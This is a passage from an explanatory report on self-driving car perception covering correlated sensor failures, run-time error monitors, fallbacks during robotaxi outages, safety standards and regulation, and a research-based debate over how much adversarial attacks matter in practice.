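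These were toy problems on which the networks made many more errors than a car could tolerate, so the figures may not apply to cameras and lidar. A developer would have to measure the correlation for its own sensors, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving it is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly.

Weather can cause different sensors to fail together. Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) accepts that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the errors differ because the camera may miss an object while the lidar may report one that isn't there. This difference offers only partial reassurance, since fog also weakens the echoes from real objects, so a lidar can miss them too.

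Sensors that rely on different physics can also fail together because of their software. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), algorithms for both radar and lidar sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background, which makes it more likely that both will miss it. Two detectors trained on the same recordings may fail on the same unfamiliar vehicle. Possenti and colleagues also list faults between sensors, such as vibration that shifts their relative positions or clocks that drift out of sync. These faults can make the combined output wrong even when each sensor works correctly.

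Redundant sensors can still fail together if a single network fuses their data. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a system built to need cameras, radar and lidar together may fail when mud covers one lens, whereas with independent channels, radar and lidar alone could keep the car driving safely.

A car with independent channels still needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer real obstacles but also brakes for false detections from either one. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, false braking becomes rarer, but the car ignores every obstacle that either channel misses.

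### The camera-only dispute

The arguments for Tesla's camera-only approach are its low cost, the plentiful driving data, and the fact that people drive mainly by sight. Elon Musk has also argued that lidar and radar reduce safety, because the software has to choose between sensors when their readings conflict.

Park and colleagues' first result gives that last argument some support, since a poorly integrated sensor lowered accuracy. But removing a sensor can also remove a warning about something the remaining sensors miss. If glare hides a pedestrian from the cameras, lidar or radar might still detect the pedestrian and cause the software to slow the car. Waymo and other developers who use several types of sensor argue that the combination makes such a miss less likely.

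Measured comparisons favour combining sensor types. In the nuScenes tests by Dong and colleagues, the detector with cameras and lidar scored far higher than the camera-only one, especially in simulated snow. However, nuScenes contains only 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or about five and a half hours of driving, so these scores do not test Tesla's claim that cameras are sufficient with vastly more data. The benchmark also rewards precise distance estimates, which favours lidar, but a car may not need that much precision to drive safely.

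Crash records cannot settle the dispute over lidar and radar. Nobody has shown that radar would have prevented Tesla's crashes in poor visibility, and Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in software, maps and where they drive, as well as in sensors. A fair test would be to train versions of one system, with and without lidar and radar, on the same large set of recordings and compare how often each misses something that matters to the car's path.

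### Monitors that look for failures

Possenti and colleagues note that sensor fusion can hide a failing sensor without identifying it. Cars therefore also need run-time monitors, which are programs that check perception while the car is driving.

The simplest monitors check the sensor data. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), for example, software that uses camera images to track the car's movement can report an underexposed image, and a lidar scan with many points in exactly the same place reveals a fault in the lidar. Other monitors raise an alarm when the object detector's confidence is low. This works badly for missed objects, because the detector gives no confidence score to an object it hasn't detected.

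A third approach is to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows a monitor flagging armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats in lidar scans as unfamiliar. Earlier methods also flagged ordinary tree trunks in forests, which could make a car brake for no reason.

Monitors can also check for consistency between sensors and over time. If radar reports a car 40 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier ones. If the car was 41 metres ahead a moment ago, the prediction agrees with the radar, so the camera is probably wrong. The improvement may be modest, because including several moments in time only slightly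 improved fault identification in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022).

### False alarms and missed failures

Two rates describe a monitor's performance:

false-alarm rate = error-free frames with an alarm / all error-free frames

miss rate = frames with an error but no alarm / all frames with an error

A more sensitive setting lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured this trade-off on nuScenes. Their monitor looks at the internal activity of a lidar detector over four frames and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. The detector had done so in 918 of 6,019 test frames. The last two columns below follow from the published rates:

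| Errors caught | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 23.9% | about 1,220 | 27% |
| 80% | 20% | 50.2% | about 2,560 | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 64.2% | about 3,270 | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 75.9% | about 3,870 | 18% |

Alarms raised at random would be genuine 15% of the time, so the monitor is not much better than chance at its most sensitive settings. At the test's rate of two frames per second, a monitor set to catch 80% of the errors would raise about one false alarm every second, and the car could not brake for each one. If the detector made errors in only 1% of frames, fewer than 2% of the alarms at this setting would be genuine.

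The test is strict in that it counts every missed road user in the corridor, including distant ones that the car has plenty of time to detect later. A monitor designed to detect only dangerous misses might do better. Yatbaz and colleagues propose their monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

Yatbaz and colleagues also calculated AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a random frame with an error than to a random frame without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their monitor scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. The researchers think this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more that the detector recognises with high confidence.

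Monitors for other tasks have done better. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors that predict errors in a lane-mapping system and an end-to-end planner. Monitors that used the models' internal states reached an AUROC of 0.780 for lanes and 0.868 for planning. Monitors that used only external information, such as the predicted lanes or the car's speed and planned path, reached 0.825 and 0.924. Access to the internal states added no clear benefit, so an external monitor may be enough for these tasks.

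Even after the lane monitor rejected the 40% of frames it scored as riskiest, 23.5% of the remaining frames had lanes misplaced by more than half a metre on average.

A monitor must also react quickly. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses make a crash unavoidable. At 20 frames per second, those five frames last a quarter of a second. A monitor that waits for several alarms in a row to avoid reacting to false ones may use up that time.

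### Slowing down and handing over

The mildest response to a credible alarm is to slow down enough to stop within the distance the car can still see clearly. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car that can see 40 metres ahead must stay below about 43 mph. If fog cuts the visible distance to 20 metres, the limit falls to about 29 mph. Slowing down suits uncertain alarms because a car can do it many times a day with little disruption. On a freeway, however, a car that slows sharply risks being hit from behind.

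If slowing down is not enough, a Level 3 system prompts the driver to take over. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes monitors that trigger this handover when they predict that perception will perform badly. The prediction has to come early because drivers who have stopped watching the road need time to respond.

A 2019 analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from the automated system, but many of those studies put drivers in urgent situations. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers who had no need to hurry took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers roughly 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and 800 metres in 26. A driver may also take the wheel before understanding the traffic well enough to make a good decision.

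A warning time based on the average response time would be too short for many drivers. The system therefore has to keep driving safely until the driver responds, and it needs another fallback in case the driver never does.

### Remote assistance and stopping

A driverless car can request remote assistance. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the car, for instance about how to handle a confusing junction, while the car still does the driving. This works when the car has already stopped or has time to wait, but it cannot prevent a collision that is a second away.

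If the car cannot continue safely, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Its safety depends on where the car stops. A parking space is usually safe, but stopping in a traffic lane exposes passengers to other vehicles and can block an ambulance. Finding a better place to stop requires perception, which may be the part that has failed.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights, showing the limits of both fallbacks. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that this is right. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark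 signals that day, but that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog, which left cars waiting for answers in streets that were already congested.

As with the two sensors, a staffing estimate that assumes independent requests is too low when one event causes them all. Suppose each of 800 cars requests help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. About 13 members of staff are then busy at any moment. If an outage makes every car request help once every five minutes, the company needs 160.

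During power outages in San Francisco, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and directed its cars to pull over or return to base. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive wrote that the reported locations were clear but her staff were still finding new ones.

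GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises Fast Company magazine's later investigation of public records. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone. Some of the stops may have been ordinary waits in gridlock, but the delayed ambulance and the cars that people had to move show that the fallback itself caused harm.

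Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. It has since begun giving its cars information about power outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures.

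A stopped car also needs battery power, because without it the car can't pull over, even if remote staff tell it to. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, and Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked the road for hours.

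### Restricting where and when the cars drive

An operator can avoid some of these situations by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), for example by suspending service on a freeway, in a neighbourhood or everywhere in certain weather. It can do this within hours, as Waymo did with roads likely to flood, whereas new software can take weeks to develop, test and install. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

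A service restriction has to take effect before the cars reach the hazard. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance but did not pause service until about 11 a.m. One of its cars blocked a flooded junction, and another became disabled on a different street. An earlier pause might have prevented both incidents, but it would also have cancelled rides on streets that were still dry.

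The service was still paused at 3 p.m. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week across all its cities, according to GSMinfo, or about 3,000 an hour on average, so a pause of several hours in one of its largest markets could cancel thousands. Some of those passengers will travel with human drivers in the same rain. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in ordinary rain, a restriction much broader than the hazard could increase total injuries. Using a map to close only flood-prone streets would disrupt fewer rides than a citywide closure, but this works only if the map includes the streets that flood.

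## Standards, safety cases and legal duties

Vehicle safety standards mostly set out how to look for hazards, what to do about them and what records to keep. They rarely set a limit on how often a detector may miss a pedestrian. The ISO and UL documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, while UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it.

### What the vehicle standards require

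| Standard | Subject | What it means for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | Detect a broken image sensor or corrupted memory and bring the car to a safe state |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without any fault | Find the scenes in which an intact detector misses people, and reduce the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning in road vehicles | Set and justify requirements for the model and its training data, and monitor it after release |
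| UL 4600 | The safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the detector is good enough for its role in the vehicle |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Rate possible attacks by harm and feasibility, and deal with the serious ones |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity as a condition of approval | Have an authority certify the manufacturer's system for managing such attacks |

Under ISO 26262, developers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. At level D, the target for random hardware failures that could cause the hazard is less than one per 100 million hours. This target does not cover perception errors, such as a neural network mislabeling a cyclist.

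ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the neural network itself. Developers work out what the model must do for the vehicle to be safe, then check whether the training data is adequate for that, for example whether it includes enough wheelchair users at night. They set their own thresholds and must justify them. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must cover and requires independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

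None of these documents clearly covers an attacker putting stickers on a stop sign. ISO 21448 leaves security threats to the cybersecurity standards, but Regulation 155's list of threats mostly concerns communications, software updates and access to the vehicle's systems, none of which a sticker involves. An engineer using ISO/SAE 21434 could still include the attack and rate its feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the model that an attacker would need.

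None of these standards sets a numerical requirement for adversarial robustness. A useful minimum would have to specify the attack as well as the score, because a detector that withstands small pixel changes may still fail against a sticker.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

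| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a lit crossing, whom the car detects in tests | A pedestrian in front of a low sun, whom the cameras miss in tests |
| Unknown | An unusual costume that nobody has tested but the car would recognise | An unusual load that nobody has tested and that would hide the person carrying it |

Testing reveals hazardous scenarios that developers did not know about. Developers then improve the software, add a sensor or restrict where the car drives, and test again to check that the scenarios are no longer hazardous. They must also argue that the risk from hazards they have not found is acceptably low.

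The unknown hazardous group shrinks slowly if it consists of many rare scenes. Suppose 1,000 kinds of scene would each make a car fail, and each kind occurs on average once in 10 million miles. The chance that a particular kind has not appeared after N miles is e^(−N/10,000,000). If the developer recognises and fixes every kind that appears, without creating new problems, the results are:

| Test miles | Kinds of scene not yet met | Average distance between failures |
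|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 miles |
| 100,000 | 990 | 10,100 miles |
| 1 million | 905 | 11,100 miles |
| 10 million | 368 | 27,000 miles |
| 50 million | 7 | 1.5 million miles |

Simulation can speed up the discovery of unknown hazards, but only in scenes that its designers or search algorithms can generate. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), for example by keeping the car off freeways, avoids some unknown hazards without anyone having to find them.

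### A safety case for detecting pedestrians at night

A safety case links a claim to evidence through an argument, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step. Here is an invented fragment:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry city streets at night, at up to 30 mph, the car detects a pedestrian in its path too late to stop in no more than 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Argument | With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 22 metres to stop, so detection at 25 metres is early enough |
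| Evidence | Track tests confirm the stopping distance, and the car detected the pedestrian by 25 metres in all 3,000 recorded night encounters |
| Assumption | The pedestrians in the recordings resemble those the car will meet |

If a car detects no one too late in 3,000 independent recorded encounters with people at night, the 95% upper bound on its rate of late detection is about 1 in 1,000. This bound assumes that the recordings represent the people the car will meet. A real claim would probably have to be much stricter, but this assumption would still be the most likely to fail. Suppose 2% of the people the car meets at night are pushing bicycles or wearing unusual clothing, and the recordings include nobody like them. If the car detects one in ten of these people too late, its overall rate is at least 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500, which is twice the claimed limit.

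The developer can check the assumption after release by counting pedestrians the car first detects at less than 25 metres. The count will leave out anyone the car never detects, unless another sensor or a human reviewer finds the encounter.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules on fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the same requirements take two forms. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and countries that apply it must accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no such mutual recognition.

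Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a formal notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted and take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the agreement's 62 parties object. At least 13 would have to object to stop it.

Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and show that their tests, including simulations, are credible, UN News (2026) reports. They must also provide a safety case, monitor vehicles in service and record data. The benchmark is a driving system at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft did not reduce this benchmark to a single performance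 figure. Meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, also describe drafts that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

This flexibility allows for different sensors and designs, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement. Working papers from autumn 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, show that some details are unsettled. A British paper lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provisions. Japan has proposed reviewing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to trace the cause of a crash.

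Monitoring may help to capture near misses, which crash reports omit. A European Commission paper tested simple warning signs on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance. This result is promising, although recognising a recorded crash is easier than predicting one.

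The EU has its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China told the UN working party that it was preparing a national regulation based on the global draft but more detailed.

### US federal rules and California

No US federal standard specifies how well an automated driving system must perceive its surroundings. NHTSA has long encouraged manufacturers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but these tend to be high-level, and the agency neither approves nor comments on them (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

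NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026 and may include chapters on safety cases, testing and construction zones. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a complete new version is unlikely before then. Because the US voted for the global regulation, the government must consider it for national law but does not have to adopt it.

Under rules that California's DMV finalised on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer needs a safety case to test or deploy automated vehicles. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover faults, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The description of testing may, but need not, explain how the testing covers known and unknown unsafe scenarios, the division used in ISO 21448. Covington notes that commenters objected to a definition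 broader than UL 4600's, but the DMV kept it.

Several provisions in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* concern perception more directly:

- The manufacturer must identify weather in which the car cannot drive reliably, and describe how it recognises weather that requires it to stop.
- It must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its ODD.
- The car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.
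- The car must meet current industry standards for defending against "cyber-attacks, unauthorized intrusions, or false vehicle control commands".

The last provision has the same gap as Regulation 155, since a misleading sticker is not clearly any of these.

A light-duty driverless car must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before commercial deployment. In the invented example above, those 100,000 miles would reveal only about 10 of the 1,000 kinds of hazardous scene. Testing over that distance can expose common failures, but the safety case needs other evidence about rare ones.

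California's DMV can restrict a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The new regulations also opened the state to driverless heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union is challenging that part in court (CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*).

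### When a transcription tool is a medical device

In the US, UK and EU, the answer depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. The same speech recogniser can therefore be part of a medical device in one product and of ordinary office software in another:

| Function | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Generally not a device | Usually not a device | Generally not a device |
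| Summarises a consultation as a note | Generally not a device if it only supports record-keeping | Probably a device | Depends on the intended medical purpose |
| Suggests a diagnosis or treatment | Often a device, with an exception for some decision support | Device | Device, usually in Class IIa or higher |

The US exception comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and requires, among other conditions, that a clinician be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. The Act also excludes administrative software, so an AI scribe can write clinical notes without the Food and Drug Administration having reviewed the software.

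In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance that an AI scribe that uses generative AI to summarise is probably a medical device, and told health services to require at least Class I status. Makers of devices in this class, the lowest, generally declare their own compliance, so Class I status doesn't show that a regulator has measured how often the scribe invents a symptom. NHS standards also require both the supplier and the organisation using the software to prepare clinical safety cases, with a log of hazards such as a wrong drug or dose.

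Under EU law, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or higher. An outside body must assess it, and this requirement makes an AI-based device "high-risk" under the EU AI Act. A scribe in Class I avoids both the outside assessment and this high-risk classification, even though an error in its note could affect treatment.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

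The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Article 15 also requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats to address where appropriate, but sets no minimum score. An amendment delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including some in policing, asylum and the courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

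The Act's high-risk duties may not apply to a tool that only transcribes a police or asylum interview, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk. The exemption is harder to justify if an official relies on the transcript to judge whether someone is lying.

Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on them. This duty can cover the language model that writes a clinical note, but the European Commission's guidelines give a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose. A duty to mark machine-generated text has applied to new systems since August 2026. It exempts tools that do not substantially alter their input. This exemption probably covers a plain transcript but may not cover a summary.

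The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars. The EU must instead take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

### Do standards and safety cases reduce failures?

There is little direct evidence on whether these standards reduce failures. No well-known study compares failure rates between otherwise similar driving systems developed with and without them. Such a comparison would be difficult because companies that invest heavily in standards probably also invest in better sensors, more testing and more engineers. The UN and California rules are too new to have produced useful before-and-after data.

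Other industries have used safety cases for longer, with mixed results. The 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations in Britain. Defenders say safety cases make operators examine major hazards systematically. But Britain also changed its regulator and working practices after the fire, so later improvements cannot be attributed to safety cases alone.

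A safety case can miss serious dangers, as it did for the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case had failed because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe and treated the work as paperwork.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a similar criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this, and recommended looking for ways it could be unsafe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who defend safety cases, agree that this bias is a danger. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for developers to record and investigate reasons each claim might be false.

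That would improve the pedestrian example, since a reviewer looking for counterexamples might ask about people pushing bicycles. But a good review depends on access to the evidence. California requires a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description of its evidence, rather than all the underlying data. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts, so the requirement's value will depend partly on how often it does.

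## How much adversarial robustness matters in deployment

Researchers disagree about how much deliberate attacks matter once a perception system is in use. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call adversarial examples "a huge risk" for self-driving applications. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on defences studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. Both accept that crafted inputs can fool the models, but they disagree about the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

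### Cheaper ways to attack

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this takes no expertise and works in any light, from any angle and on any model. Stop signs also blow over in storms, so developers already have to make cars safe at junctions where the sign is missing. If they succeed, an attacker gains little from a sticker that keeps cars from recognizing the sign.

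Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with a change nobody would notice, and found no compelling example. They accept that a subtle change is easier to deny and may be usable for longer. A bag over a sign alerts human drivers and prompts a repair, whereas stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for months. A bag would therefore suit an attacker who wants one crash today, but it would be a poor substitute for stickers if the goal is to make many driverless cars fail over several weeks.

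In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument from computer security, where attackers are numerous and often earn money. They examined roughly 9,000 web pages from July 2022 for which a company's phishing detector had given uncertain results. Most of the pages were unlike the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

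The choice between a crude attack and a crafted one depends partly on how often people can reuse the crafted one:

cost per success = (D + n·m) / (n·s)

Here D is the cost of designing the attack, m the cost of each use, n the number of uses and s the chance that one use succeeds. Suppose a pattern costs $50,000 to design and $20 to print and put up each time, and works half the time. One success then costs about $100,000 if attackers use the pattern once, but $140 if they use it 1,000 times. A $20 traffic cone that nearly always stops a car is still cheaper, so the pattern makes sense only if the attacker wants to do something a cone can't.

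Researchers rarely estimate these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own time.

### Whether attacks last as a car moves

A second argument for the sceptics is that a pattern may work only from a narrow range of distances. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those with the most effective pattern designed against it. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of those with the pattern, so the pattern had almost no effect.

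In the same experiment, however, another pattern worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues designed it using a sign classifier and tested it on YOLO. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 70% as many altered signs as unaltered ones, but at 1.5 metres only 23% as many. They explain that this pattern was coarser, so it remained visible from further away. Distance therefore weakens some patterns, but an attacker can choose one that suits the distance.

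Five months later, three of the four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that physical objects did fool both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the patterns needed large changes to the image. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that object tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Attacks that account for a car's movement can therefore keep working, at least against research systems, but on commercial cars, published patterns mostly failed to hide signs.

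### When a robust model is worth its cost

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so they pay off only if attacks are common or costly enough. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), calculate the break-even point. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate under attack as it is on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when:

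z = p·A

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the drop in accuracy from the ordinary model to the robust one, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

An error under attack may cost more than an ordinary one. If it costs k times as much, the same assumptions give a break-even share of:

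p = z / (k·A − (k − 1)·z)

Suppose the ordinary model is 85% accurate and the robust one loses 8.5 percentage points, the average loss Bunzel found on ImageNet. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model does less harm overall only when more than 10% of inputs are attacked. If an error under attack is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about one input in 9,000. At 20 camera frames per second, that is still one attacked frame every seven and a half minutes, far more often than any attacks in the public record.

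The result depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured for cars. An ordinary missed detection in one frame usually does no harm because the tracker compensates for it, whereas an attack designed to last for many frames could cause a crash, so k could be well above 1,000. The accuracy loss also varies, and it was much smaller for the stop-sign detector that Wu, Guo and colleagues trained than for the ImageNet models.

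Raff and colleagues recommend trying other measures first, such as restricting who can submit inputs, checking a random sample of predictions by hand and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. They make an exception for models that attackers have stolen or can extract from a product. This exception is relevant to Whisper, whose weights are public, and to Tesla, whose cars anyone can buy and take apart. Waymo's models would be harder to obtain because it doesn't sell its robotaxis.

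### What people have done to robotaxis

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work to support the claim that there is no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients. However, that paper is about software that detects network intrusions, so it is not a new search for attacks on cars or transcripts.

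People do interfere with robotaxis, but they use much simpler methods. In 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel disabled dozens of driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to KQED. Mission Local reported that company staff could arrive within about ten minutes to free a car, and Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protests had little impact on its fleet.

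Other incidents were more violent. A crowd in San Francisco threw a firework into an empty Waymo in February 2024, and people burned several Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Waymo also suspended service in large parts of central San Francisco during those protests, according to Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared*. Prosecutors accused a man of putting a cone on a Waymo's sensors in July 2025 and damaging several other cars over the following weeks (CBS News, *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*). In 2026, another man climbed onto a Waymo in Los Angeles and tore out parts while traffic waited (IBTimes Australia, *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*).

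In Denver, one man has stopped Waymo's cars, by parking in front of them and placing cones around them, and thrown eggs at them about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports a cost to Waymo of about $2,000 so far. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would come to at least $24,000 for 30 cars. Prosecutors initially declined to file charges because the eggs had caused no damage, but they are still collecting evidence, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

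None of these cases involved a crafted input. A cone on the bonnet works because the car recognises it and treats it as a construction hazard, as Cuthbertson explains. A more robust detector would not help and might make the trick more reliable. The car needs to work out that a cone on its own bonnet doesn't mark roadworks.

A person can also stop a self-driving car by standing close to it. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo with three passengers inside for six minutes, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). The car drove off only when he moved far enough away. Waymo could program its cars to push past an attacker, but they might injure someone who had only stepped into the road.

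Interference with audio systems has also been crude. In 2017, a Burger King television advert made Google Home speakers describe a hamburger by asking them about it. Gilmer and colleagues describe video pirates who crop a boxing broadcast or film it from a television screen so that copyright software won't recognise it. There is no well-known case of someone using a crafted sound to falsify a medical or legal transcript.

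### How much the missing attacks prove

The public record leaves out attacks that nobody recognises. A burning car makes the news, but a car that misses a sign because of a sticker may look like an ordinary failure. If investigators had a 1 in 20 chance of recognising each attack, there would be a 36% chance (0.95^20) that they recognised none of 20 attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

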